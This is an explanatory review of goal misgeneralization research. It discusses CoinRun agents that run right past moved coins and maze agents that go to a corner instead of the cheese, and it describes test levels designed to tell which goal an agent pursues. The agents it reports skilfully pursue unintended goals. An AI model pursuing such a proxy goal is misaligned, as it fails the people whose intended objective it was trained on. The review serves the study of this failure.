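# Test environments that show whether a trained agent seeks a place, a direction or an object

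## Why training behaviour cannot show what an agent seeks

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its surroundings, picks an action, and sometimes receives a reward, a number that its designers have attached to the outcome they want. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that the actions that led to reward become more likely. The result is a policy, the learned rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Much of the research uses simple video games and mazes that software generates afresh for every attempt. Each layout, with its walls, objects and start position, is called a level.

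Suppose every training level has a coin against a wall at its right-hand end, and touching the coin earns the only reward. After enough practice, the agent runs to the coin every time. It may well have learned to fetch coins, but an agent that had learned to run right until something stopped it, or to run to the wall, would take the same steps and collect the same reward in every one of those levels. Watching the agent in more of these levels does not help, because all three agents behave alike in them. The training algorithm cannot distinguish them either, because it works from the same behaviour and rewards. Moving the coin to another part of the level can show whether the agent seeks the coin.

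In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) moved the coin in a platform game called CoinRun. Their agent generally ignored the coin and kept running right, even through the end wall when they made it passable. Goal misgeneralization is skilled pursuit of an unintended goal in new conditions, after training on a correct reward. The reward in CoinRun was correct because it came only from coins.

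Here, "seeks" describes an agent's behaviour, not what goes on inside it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, count behaviour as consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well in a given setting. By this definition, the agent need not represent the goal internally or desire it, and the same behaviour can be consistent with several goals.

### How two goals come to share one behaviour

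*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same set of optimal policies under every condition that occurs in training. For example, an environment can be ambiguous between a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the coin's usual cell, because the best policy under either is to run to the right-hand end.

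Their Lemma 1 considers a training procedure that might return any agent that acts optimally in training. Suppose the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and another goal, and that under some conditions outside training, every agent pursuing the other goal does very badly by the intended one. Then the procedure may return an agent that pursues the other goal under those conditions. The lemma shows that this can happen, but not how often. Real training algorithms favour some of the agents that fit over others, and researchers call these leanings inductive biases. Langosco and colleagues expect the learned goal to be easier to learn than the intended one, because it rests on simpler features or because progress towards it shows up more often. That is a reasonable guess about which way an agent will err, but it still needs to be tested.

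A similar problem arose earlier in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer a reward function from the behaviour of someone who already performs the task well. Amin and Singh, whose analysis Langosco and colleagues borrow, distinguish two ways this inference can fail. In the first, which is harmless, researchers can't infer the scale of the rewards because doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The second, experimental unidentifiability, arises when the observed behaviour is optimal under two reward functions that would call for different behaviour in some other situation. The coin-and-wall case is an example, and the remedy is to create such a situation and observe the agent in it.

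Even an observer who knew an agent's goal could not always predict what it would do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical system that chooses between two treatments to maximise the average outcome score. The system might be using either of two models of how treatment, blood pressure and outcome are related, and the models agree on every observation from the original patients. The patients then start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The two treatments now have average scores of 0.2 and 0.8 under one model, and 0.8 and 0.4 under the other. The system's choice therefore depends on which model it uses, and the original patients' records don't show which one that is.

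In the coin game, too, an agent might seek the coin but locate it by the wall, because the coin always stood there in training. If the coin is moved, this agent still runs to the wall, as an agent that seeks the wall would. Behaviour starts to count as evidence against coin-seeking only when the agent can see the coin clearly and walks away from it.

### Five goals and the frames they need

A goal hypothesis is a candidate statement of what the agent seeks, precise enough to predict where it will go in a new level. "It prefers the right-hand side" is too loose, since it doesn't settle where the agent would stop in a longer level. For an agent whose reward always lay in the same place, five kinds of hypothesis are worth keeping apart:

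- An object goal is to reach a thing that the agent recognises by its appearance, wherever it lies.
- A location goal is to reach a fixed position in some reference frame, whatever lies there.
- A direction goal is to move one way as far as possible. It has no end point of its own, so the agent stops where the level stops it.
- A landmark goal is to reach a feature that stood beside the reward in training, such as an end wall.
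- A displacement goal is to move a fixed distance and direction from the start, for instance eight cells to the right.

Every goal except the object goal has to be stated in coordinates, which require a reference frame, meaning something that positions and directions are measured against. The object goal doesn't need one because the coin itself marks the target. *The role of perception and action on the use of allocentric information*, a study of how people locate things in a virtual environment, describes a reference frame as a choice of where to put the origin and how to orient the axes. Németh, Stojić and Nadasdy (2025), in *Navigating space and the developing mind*, review the two broad families of frames that psychologists use. Egocentric frames have their origin in the observer's eye, head or body. Allocentric frames are attached to the surroundings, such as a building or the boundaries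 of a room. For a trained agent, the frame could be attached to the image it receives, the level, the room if it is a robot, its start position or its own body.

Location, landmark and displacement goals are all instructions to go to a point at a given offset from an origin. The origin is a fixed point of the level or the image for a location goal, the wall for a landmark goal, and the start for a displacement goal. A direction goal needs an axis but no origin. Psychologists make a similar distinction. According to *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?*, Klatzky treats an object's location relative to its surroundings and its heading relative to an outside direction as separate kinds of spatial representation.

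Animals can do the tracking that a displacement goal requires. Németh and colleagues describe path integration as keeping a running sum of the straight stretches travelled since the start, using the body's own sense of movement, so that the animal always knows its position relative to where it set out. They argue that this can work in both egocentric and allocentric frames. "Eight cells right" is therefore ambiguous, because "right" could be defined by the level or by the agent's body. If the agent always faces the same way, its behaviour cannot show which definition it uses.

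Anyone who claims that an agent seeks a location has to specify what that location is relative to, which can itself be in dispute. *The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space*, a review of work on rats, describes an experiment in which Hamilton and colleagues moved a pool of water within the laboratory. Adult rats tended strongly to swim to where the escape platform would have been relative to the pool, not the room. Hamilton and colleagues concluded that the rats followed a direction. The review offers another interpretation, that the rats located the platform by the pool's edge and used cues in the room only to work out the pool's orientation. The experiment is evidence against the rats seeking a location in the room, but it does not show whether they sought a direction or a location in the pool.

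### Separating tests and competence checks

A separating test is a level in which two goal hypotheses predict visibly different behaviour. The idea is older than machine learning. In one version of the water maze, a standard experiment described in *Place vs. Response Learning*, rats learn to escape to a platform that has a visible cue and always stands in the same spot. The experimenter then moves the platform. Researchers usually conclude that a rat has learned a place if it swims to the old spot, and that it has learned to approach the cue if it swims to the platform's new position. For trained agents, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally defines which levels distinguish two goals, by comparing the policies that are best for each goal.

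Amin and Singh showed that, in principle, a sufficiently rich set of such levels can identify the goal. According to Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, this result assumes that the agent observes everything, acts optimally for whatever it pursues and generalises perfectly to new environments, and that the experimenter is free to design those environments. Arghal and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold for agents built on language models. Perfect generalisation is a problem for every kind of agent, because a test that separates possible goals works by taking the agent outside the conditions it learned in.

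An agent that fails to reach the coin in a new level may be seeking something else, or it may be lost. Shah and colleagues give an example of the second case, using an agent that could navigate a three-dimensional landscape to visit coloured spheres in order. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and missed the reward. This failure doesn't show what its goal was, because the agent was no longer acting coherently.

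A separating test therefore needs a competence check, meaning evidence that the agent can still act skilfully in the changed level. Definitions differ on how much evidence is enough. Langosco and colleagues require low reward together with behaviour that looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like an unoptimised routine. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They count it as capable if a little further training would make it good at the task, compared with learning from scratch, though they call this account provisional. The extra condition matters in the coin game. If the reward always lay to the right, training never required a step to the left, so an agent that fails to fetch a coin from behind its start might seek coins but be unable to walk back. A little training with coins on the left would help to decide. If the agent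 needs only a handful of attempts to learn the task and an untrained agent needs thousands, the trained agent already had most of the skill.

Another check is to score the agent on the unintended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this for maze agents that earned little reward in changed levels, and found that the agents scored high on the unintended goal there. An agent that could no longer act competently would have scored badly on both goals.

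A changed level can also be harder without being strange. Arghal and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B steer through grids towards a stated goal square. The task stayed the same, but the share of the model's moves that were optimal fell steadily as the grids grew and as obstacles became denser. A drop in success between the training level and the test level can therefore come from difficulty alone, which is a reason to keep path lengths and obstacles comparable where the design allows it.

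Testing what an agent seeks is worthwhile only if the agent behaves consistently when the level changes, and agents can do so. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach particular coloured shapes in small mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for 276 pairs of objects. Training had not fixed how an agent should choose between two objects, but when they gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice for about 90 per cent of the pairs they had held back. This supports attributing goals to similar agents outside training, in levels changed in similar ways, but it doesn't justify doing so for every agent and every change.

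### One corridor, four layouts

A corridor one cell high is enough to show how the five goals differ. In training, its cells are numbered 0 to 10 from the left. The agent starts at cell 2, the coin is at cell 10, and a solid wall fills cell 11. The agent ends at cell 10 whether its goal is to reach the coin, reach cell 10, go as far right as it can, reach the cell beside the wall, or reach the cell eight cells from the start.

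Four changed layouts pull these descriptions apart:

- Layout A moves only the coin, to cell 0.
- Layout B moves only the start, to cell 0.
- Layout C puts the coin at cell 0 and makes the wall at cell 11 passable, with the corridor running on to cell 20.
- Layout D has the start at cell 1, the coin at cell 0, a passable wall at cell 16 and the end of the corridor at cell 20.

| Goal | Where it ends | Training | A | B | C | D |
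|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | the coin's cell | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Location | cell 10 of the level | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Direction | the last cell on the right | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Landmark | the cell just left of the wall | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Displacement | the start plus 8 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 9 |

Layout A is the obvious first experiment. If an agent ends at cell 10 when it could have walked back, it doesn't seek the coin, but this result doesn't show which of the other four goals it has. The coin lies behind the start because an agent with any of those goals would have run over a coin at cell 5 on its way and collected the reward by accident.

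In layout B the coin stays put, so an agent that ends at cell 10 might be seeking the coin, the cell, the wall or the rightward direction. That result rules out only the displacement goal. Layout C needs the passable wall because a solid one would stop an agent with a direction goal in the same cell as an agent with a landmark goal, however long the corridor is. The far end of the corridor must also look different from the wall at cell 11. Otherwise, cell 20 would be beside an end wall too, and two cells would satisfy the landmark goal.

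The location goal and the landmark goal are still tied at 10 in every column after layouts A, B and C. Layout D separates them by giving all five goals different end points in a single level.

This layout is also the furthest from training. The start, the coin and the wall have all moved, the agent can now walk through the wall, and the corridor is almost twice as long. The agent is more likely to fail here than in A or B, and its failures can be mistaken for evidence of a goal. The coin is one step from the start, so an agent that wavers at the beginning may reach it by accident and look like a coin-seeker. An agent with a direction goal that has learned not to push against walls would halt at cell 15, which is the landmark prediction. Cells 9 and 10 are neighbours, so if the agent stops imprecisely, the displacement and location goals are hard to distinguish. Repeated runs would help with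 the wavering and the imprecise stops. The halt at the wall needs a separate competence check, such as evidence that the agent goes through passable walls when it has a reason to.

The location row also depends on the frame, because its entries count cells from the left end of the level. If the agent sees the corridor as an image shrunk to fit its whole length, a location near the image's right edge is cell 10 in training but about cell 20 in layouts C and D. A location goal in the image frame would therefore look like a direction goal. Drawing every corridor at the same scale and from the same left edge removes this problem in the example, but the test then cannot show which frame the agent uses.

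Three levels closer to training can give the same answer as layout D. The first is layout A with its solid wall moved from cell 11 to cell 13, so that the corridor ends at cell 12. An agent with the location goal still ends at cell 10, but one with the landmark goal now ends at 12. Together with layouts B and C, this level separates every pair of the five goals. Unlike D, however, this test assumes that the agent seeks the same thing in all three levels. An agent that followed the wall when it was solid, and the rightward direction when it was not, would end at 12, 10 and 20. An agent with a direction goal would end at the same three cells, so the test could not distinguish the two.

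## CoinRun: moving the coin and opening the end wall

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents handle levels they were not trained on. The character starts at the far left and the only coin is at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

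CoinRun adds pits and monsters to the training corridor and leaves the same question open. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin beside the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents in levels where the coin was at a random spot that the character could reach.

### What the agent can see

Langosco and colleagues used the version of CoinRun in Procgen, a collection of 16 procedurally generated games. According to its documentation, *Procgen Benchmark*, the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel image centred on the character unless the user chooses to show the whole level. The settings Langosco and colleagues list keep this default, so in a level wider than the image, the agent cannot see the coin or the end wall at the start.

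Even an agent that seeks coins has to run right until a coin appears, so its steps over empty ground don't show which goal it has. The agent also can't be seeking a fixed place in the image, because the camera moves with the character and keeps it in the middle of the picture.

The agent has no memory either. Its network works from one image at a time, so it can't count its steps or remember a coin that has scrolled out of view. It would struggle to follow a displacement goal, or a location goal measured from the left end, unless the scenery showed how far it had come. And if it jumps over a coin and doesn't come back, it may simply have lost sight of the coin.

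### Coins caught by accident

The agent generally ran past the moved coin, but not always. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the same project, describes an agent that sometimes ran or jumped into the coin on its way.

Such accidents are common. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and ran it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. An agent that runs all the way through a level covers much of the ground where a coin can lie, so this figure alone doesn't show that the agent was after coins more often than not. It needs to be compared with a baseline, the share of coins an agent would get if it ignored them.

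Armstrong and colleagues' baseline was a simple program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. It got the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels, only 3.63 percentage points below the trained agent. Over 50,000 levels, a percentage like this varies by chance by a few tenths of a point, so the difference is probably real if the baseline ran on a similar number. But it doesn't show that the coin attracted the agent, because the agent had learned to dodge monsters and lava, and an agent that survives longer passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues find it plausible that this explains the whole difference.

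A better baseline is how often an equally skilled agent would touch the coin if the coin were invisible. Langosco and colleagues estimated this and found that agents trained only with the coin at the end showed goal misgeneralization less often than the baseline predicts. They offer no explanation. The coin may have attracted the agents a little. The agents may also have died or got stuck more often, which would lower the rate because a run counted as goal misgeneralization only if the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level.

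Shah and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network that did have a memory. They averaged their results over 10 training runs and tested on 1,000 episodes. The original agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible. This is the clearest evidence that seeing the coin made little difference, because the same agent played both versions.

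Armstrong and colleagues' score is quite different from the one in the 2022 paper, and they report that one of that paper's authors confirmed the use of a different baseline. Because the baselines are not interchangeable, it would be a mistake to compare 55.50 per cent with a capture rate from another experiment.

For comparison, Armstrong and colleagues built an agent that does seek coins. They used ACE, a proprietary method that compares images from the new levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training, then proposes two candidate rewards. A person chose one, and the agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on its own estimate of that reward. It then got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. The standard agent's score was less than a quarter of the way from the random program's score to this agent's.

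In one of their tests, the standard agent reaches the right-hand wall and keeps jumping against it, with the coin in full view behind the agent. In the same situation, the ACE agent turns round and fetches the coin. The ACE agent's extra training took 100,000 time steps, one two-thousandth of the standard agent's whole training. By Shah and colleagues' criterion, which is whether a little further training is enough, this suggests that the standard agent already had most of the skill needed to turn round and fetch the coin. A comparison with an untrained agent given the same extra training would make this conclusion firmer.

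Videos published by Shah and colleagues also show the agent's competence. It keeps dodging monsters and obstacles and runs to the end, but earns nothing before time runs out. They hand-picked some of these videos, but the page *CoinRun videos* adds randomly selected runs with the same description. Slides by Langosco and colleagues give an example of a different failure, in which changing the contrast of the agent's images made it fail at the game itself.

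### Opening the end wall

These results are strong evidence against an object goal, at least one aimed at a coin that the agent can recognise anywhere. Like layout A of the corridor, they do not distinguish "go right" from "go to the wall", and even the jumping against the wall is consistent with both.

Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. If its true rate of stopping were even one in twenty, the chance of seeing no stops in 114 independent runs would be about 0.3 per cent. The agent also went past the place where the coin had always been, so the result counts against a location goal there as well as a landmark goal at the wall.

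Langosco and colleagues reason that an agent seeking the wall should stay at it or return to it after passing through. But training levels ended as soon as the agent touched the coin, so no agent practised standing still beside the wall, and one that sought the wall might reach it and keep running because it had nothing else to do. Returning would be stronger evidence of wall-seeking, because the wall is then behind the agent and "go right" would never bring it back. The agent did not return, but it may have had little practice at going left towards anything. A level with the wall off the direct route would be a fairer test.

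### Actor and critic

While the agent ran through the opening in the end wall, one part of its network gave the highest rating to the place just in front of the wall.

The agents were trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm with two components. The actor is the policy, and it gives a probability for each available action. The critic estimates the value of the current situation, meaning the reward still to come, with later reward counting for less. Langosco and colleagues discounted reward by a factor of 0.999 per time step, so a coin worth 10 is worth about 9.05 from 100 steps away and about 6.06 from 500, ignoring the risk of death and any rescaling of rewards.

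During training, the algorithm makes an action more likely if it leads to a better outcome than the critic estimated, and less likely if it leads to a worse one. After training, the actor chooses actions without the critic. In these agents, the actor and critic shared a network that processed the image, but each also had its own layers. Training does not ensure that the two agree in levels unlike those they were trained on.

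Langosco and colleagues averaged the critic's output over 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view, to find out what it responded to. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic was wrong to assign a high value to an end wall with no coin beside it, because an agent that never turns back can get no more reward from that point.

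"No discernible difference" does not rule out a small one. jbkjr and Langosco had earlier followed the critic's output through a single run and thought it plausible, though not certain, that the output reacted to the coin. It reacted far more strongly to the approaching wall. In the 2022 paper, maps of the pixels that most affected the value highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but they did not show that the coin had no effect.

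When the agent could pass through the end wall, its actions no longer matched the critic's value estimates. In a typical run, the critic's value estimate peaked at about the 35th time step, when the agent was just left of the wall, but the agent kept moving right. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned "move right" instead of the intended goal, while the critic had learned "move to the wall". They attribute the difference to different inductive biases.

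A plausible explanation, which these experiments don't test, is that the critic and the actor had to learn different things. The critic had to tell whether the coin was near or far, because a coin 10 steps away has a higher value than one 500 steps away, and a tall wall that appears only at the end of the level is a good sign that the coin is near. The actor had to choose which button to press, and the useful buttons were mostly the ones that moved the character right, both near the wall and on open ground, so the actor could choose well without using the wall as a cue. jbkjr and Langosco similarly propose that the actor learned to run right because that behavior is simple to express in actions.

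The critic is therefore poor evidence of what an agent seeks. An observer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, and would have been wrong all 114 times.

### Whether the network registers the coin

An agent might run past a coin because it isn't drawn to the coin, or because its network doesn't distinguish the coin from its surroundings. It is hard to tell which from behaviour alone, so researchers have also examined the network itself.

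*Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier study of a CoinRun agent's network, provided tools for finding the visual features the network responds to. On ordinary levels, one feature appeared to detect coins, and the coin seemed to raise the critic's value. jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with randomly placed coins. There, the coin generally no longer raised the value, and several features responded to coins mixed with saws or coloured ground. They called the results somewhat inconclusive, but suspected that the network's coin detection depended on the surroundings. If so, an agent could seek coins but fail to recognise one away from the wall.

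Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote both *Understanding RL Vision* and the Procgen paper, pointed out in a comment on their post that the network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the levels with random coins came from the Procgen version. The original shows information about the character's speed as grey squares in the top left corner of the image, and Procgen's version leaves them out. The network's features may therefore have changed because the squares were missing as well as because the coin had moved.

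Hilton's point weakens the evidence about features but does not affect the main behavioural results. Langosco and colleagues trained their own agents on Procgen levels, and Hilton had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. jbkjr and Langosco also ran the published network in the changed levels, where it ran right and ignored the coin, as their own agent did. It did so despite both the changed levels and the difference in versions, but the missing squares may have made the coin harder for it to detect.

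In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a PPO agent on ordinary CoinRun, then let it ask a second agent for help in levels with randomly placed coins. In one set of methods, the agent asked for help when its action probabilities showed high uncertainty. Across 1,000 levels, it again ignored the coin. It asked for help most often at the right-hand wall and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level.

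Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent realises at the wall that no coin is coming. A simpler reading is that during training the agent was never at the wall with no coin and the level still running, so it never learned what to do there. On either reading, the actor's output changes at the wall, so the agent is doing more than pressing one button regardless of what it observes.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a separate policy to decide when the second agent should take over. When this policy received the game image, it switched to the second agent 11.4 per cent of the time with the coin present and never with the coin absent. When it received only the first agent's internal features, it switched 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent with it absent, and it seemed to switch near ledges. They infer that the first agent's features do not represent the coin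 at all.

That claim goes slightly beyond the evidence. If a policy makes no use of the coin's position, the information may still be present in the features but hard to extract or not worth extracting. Trying to predict the coin's position directly from the features would give stronger evidence. Still, the result suggests that the agent barely registers the coin, rather than seeing it clearly and passing it by.

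### What else could explain the run to the right

"Go right as far as possible" is the best short description of the actor, given the tests with the moved coin and the passable end wall. Several other descriptions predict the same behavior in both tests, and testing each would require a separate level.

- **A habit of pressing right.** The agent may move right in almost any situation and jump when an obstacle comes near, with no tendency to find a way round. A level whose only route to the right begins with a few steps left would test this. An agent with a direction goal backs out of the dead end, while one with the habit stays pressed against it. The test needs a competence check, such as brief practice on detours in other levels.
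- **Seeking the far edge.** Once the agent can pass through the wall, the wall is no longer the boundary of the level, and the agent may be heading for whatever is. To test this, put a boundary that looks like the usual right-hand one just to the left of the start, and leave the right side open for as far as the agent can see. An edge-seeker goes left.
- **Seeking the wall, then running on.** This is the agent that reaches its target and has never learned to stop. In a suitable level, the path forks, with the tall wall at the end of a raised side branch and open ground continuing to the right below. The agent has to choose before it arrives, so its behaviour after arrival no longer matters.
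- **Seeking coins that it recognises only beside the wall.** Put the coin near the end wall but on a ledge above the usual route, where a runner would miss it. An agent of this kind climbs to the coin there and ignores a coin on a similar ledge in the middle of the level. Armstrong and colleagues' agent, jumping at the wall with the coin in view behind it, already counts against this explanation, though one scene can't exclude it.

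The coin also has to be out of reach or out of sight in the first two levels, so that nobody mistakes an agent that runs into it by accident for one that was seeking it.

### Adding random coins to training

If the agent runs right because the coin was always at the right end of its training levels, then moving the coin in a few of those levels should change what it learns. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels with randomly placed coins. With random coins in just 2 per cent of training levels, goal misgeneralization became much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. In these levels, an agent that runs past the coin earns nothing, so running right and reaching the coin no longer always earn the same reward.

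In a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post, adamShimi read their plot as showing that the 2 per cent had cut these failures to about a third. He also noticed that capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, became more frequent as random coins were added. He guessed that agents might learn that running right was no longer enough before they could do anything better, but nobody in that exchange tested this. The increase in capability failures is a reason to report deaths separately, because an agent that dies early can't run past the coin.

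Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could lie from the end of the level, rather than how often it moved. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent learned to collect coins placed anywhere in the level. That range included only three positions, because the researchers placed the coin at intervals of 10 per cent of the level's length. Varying the reward's position may not work as easily in other games. In the maze experiment of the 2022 paper, agents kept using location until the region where the reward could appear was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have since measured the effect of separating levels under several training methods.

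In Shah and colleagues' levels the character always started at the left-hand end, so even a coin placed "anywhere" lay at the start or to its right, and the agents never had to look for one to the left. An agent that runs right and swerves towards any coin it sees would collect these coins as reliably as one that searches in both directions. Starting the character in the middle of the level, with the coin visible to its left, would show whether the agent turns back. Starting it with the coin out of view on the left would show whether the agent searches there. An agent that fails this second test may still seek coins but have learned that they lie ahead.

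## Maze agents trained with the cheese in one corner

In CoinRun the reward always lay in one direction. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent with the reward always in one place, using a Procgen game called Maze. The agent is a mouse in a maze seen from above, and its only reward comes from reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the level. The original game can put the cheese anywhere, but Langosco and colleagues changed the generator so that the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When they then tested the agent with the cheese at random spots, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the top right corner.

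This result is easier to interpret than the one in CoinRun, because the image shows the whole maze and the cheese is always in view. The cheese is small, though. The image is 64 pixels wide and the grid is 25 cells wide, so each cell is about two and a half pixels across. The mazes also wind, so a route from the bottom left, where the mouse starts, to the top right often includes steps down and to the left. The agent has therefore practised moves that the CoinRun agent never needed.

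An agent can reach cheese that never moves without learning to look for it. Langosco and colleagues therefore trained more agents with the cheese placed at random inside a square region in the corner, which ranged from 1 to 16 cells across. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes with the cheese anywhere, but they still used location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was "quite large". The researchers found this surprising and do not specify a cut-off size.

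The sizes mean different things in different mazes. The smallest mazes are 3 by 3 cells and the largest 25 by 25, so a region 5 cells across takes in all of the smallest mazes but only one twenty-fifth of the largest. In a large maze, an agent can do very well by heading for the corner and turning off for the cheese once it is close. For most of the journey, that rule and "go to the cheese" call for the same steps. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues later varied how often the cheese left the corner, rather than how far it could lie from it.)

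### Where the two routes part

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) closely examined one of these agents. They chose the one trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5 by 5 cells, so their findings don't cover an agent whose cheese never moved. Turner, who supervised the project, also looked at the other networks and reports that the one trained at size 1 never goes out of its way for cheese and the one trained at size 2 rarely does.

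These mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest route joins any two squares. The routes from the start to the cheese and to the corner usually share a stretch and then fork. Mini and colleagues call the square at the fork the decision square. An agent that seeks the cheese and one that seeks the corner take the same steps to that square, so only an agent's behaviour from there onwards shows which of the two it seeks.

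Some mazes have no decision square because the cheese lies on the way to the corner. An agent that seeks only the corner runs into the cheese and ends the level with the full reward. The CoinRun agent also got coins by running into them, but in the maze, researchers can identify these accidental successes from the layout alone. Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and discarded every maze without a decision square. They also discarded mazes with the cheese in the training region, to test the agent outside its training conditions. That left 5,239 runs.

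Like the CoinRun agent, this one has no memory, so if the mouse takes one branch and returns to the fork, it sees the same image and has the same probability of choosing each branch as before.

An agent can take the branch that leads to the cheese and still fail to reach it. It draws its actions at random from the policy's probabilities, so a longer branch gives it more chances to make a mistake after the fork. Two members of the team, Peli Grietzer and Alexander Turner, published a separate statistical analysis as Peli and Alex. When they edited mazes by hand, they avoided this problem by measuring the probability of the first step towards the cheese at the decision square. The large analysis records only whether the agent got the cheese, so its "no cheese" outcome includes mazes in which the agent went neither to the cheese nor to the corner.

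### What predicts the choice

The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the runs that Mini and colleagues kept, so an observer who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. If the agent chose at random at every fork, with the same odds in every maze, the observer could not do better by studying the layout.

To find out whether one could, they measured three distances in each maze:

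- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. They used 80 per cent of the runs for fitting, tested the predictions on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They also refitted the regression with each distance left out in turn.

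| Distances used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

Using all three distances reduces wrong predictions from 28.6 to 17.6 per cent. All three weights are negative, so the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the distances was longer. Mini and colleagues caution against reading much into the sizes of the weights and rely instead on their signs and stability.

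In the regression, the distance between the cheese and the corner contributes most to predicting whether the agent reaches the cheese. The cheese is never on the way to the corner in these mazes, so cheese near the corner is no easier to pick up by accident. The team repeated the regression for every network trained with cheese regions of sizes 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes each, and the weight on this distance was negative for all 13. Even the agent trained with the cheese anywhere in a 15 by 15 region was less likely to reach cheese that lay far from the corner. That could be due to a leftover pull towards the corner or less practice with distant cheese, and the regression can't distinguish the two.

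### Does straight-line distance matter?

If an agent prefers rewards it can reach sooner, its choice between the cheese and the corner should depend on the number of steps to each rather than the straight-line distance, since the mouse can't walk through walls. Suppose the cheese is 20 steps from the decision square in two mazes, but is just behind a wall in one and across the maze in the other. If the path to the corner is equally long in both, the agent should make the same choice in both.

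Mini and colleagues report that straight-line distance to the cheese predicts the agent's behaviour even after they account for the number of steps. They conclude that visual closeness to the cheese helps trigger cheese-seeking. This would suggest that the policy reacts to how the scene looks rather than planning a route and comparing path lengths.

The evidence that straight-line distance has an effect of its own is thin. It's hard to separate its effect from that of the number of steps, because the two distances are strongly correlated (0.886, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the regression's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and did not lower it when Peli and Alex ran the regression on a second batch of 10,000 runs. Across the 13 networks, the weight on straight-line distance was negative for nine, zero for three and positive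 for one, whereas the weight on steps was always negative.

Hand-edited mazes give better evidence, because an editor can change one distance and keep the others fixed. Peli and Alex found that lengthening the walk to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance reliably made the agent less likely to turn towards it. Edits that change only the straight-line distance are harder to make, and they gave mixed results. Peli and Alex believe only weakly that straight-line distance matters, and Turner regretted making it a headline result in an earlier post. It seems best to treat the effect of walking distance as established and the effect of straight-line distance as an open question.

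### Two goals, or one complicated goal

Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursues more than one goal and that the maze determines which. The agent tends to go to the cheese when the cheese is near both the fork and the corner, and towards the corner when the cheese is far from both. This fits the agent's training. Peli and Alex point out that the fork was almost always inside the 5 by 5 region in training, so when the agent had to leave the route to the corner to reach the cheese, the cheese was nearby and close to the corner. The agent seems to have learned to turn towards the cheese under roughly those conditions.

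A single average would hide this. One agent might pick the cheese with a probability of 71.4 per cent at every fork, while another always picks nearby cheese and never distant cheese. If 71.4 per cent of the test mazes have the cheese nearby, both agents get the same average score. In a new maze with distant cheese, the first succeeds about seven times in ten and the second always fails.

The average also depends on which mazes are in the test. According to *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, an independent analysis of the same network, the agent found the cheese in about 40 per cent of 1,000 mazes that were 15 cells across and had the cheese in the bottom right corner. Its success rate was extremely low when the cheese was in the same corner of mazes 25 cells across. The 71 per cent success rate therefore describes one agent in one collection of mazes, and success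 rates should be reported with a breakdown by cheese position.

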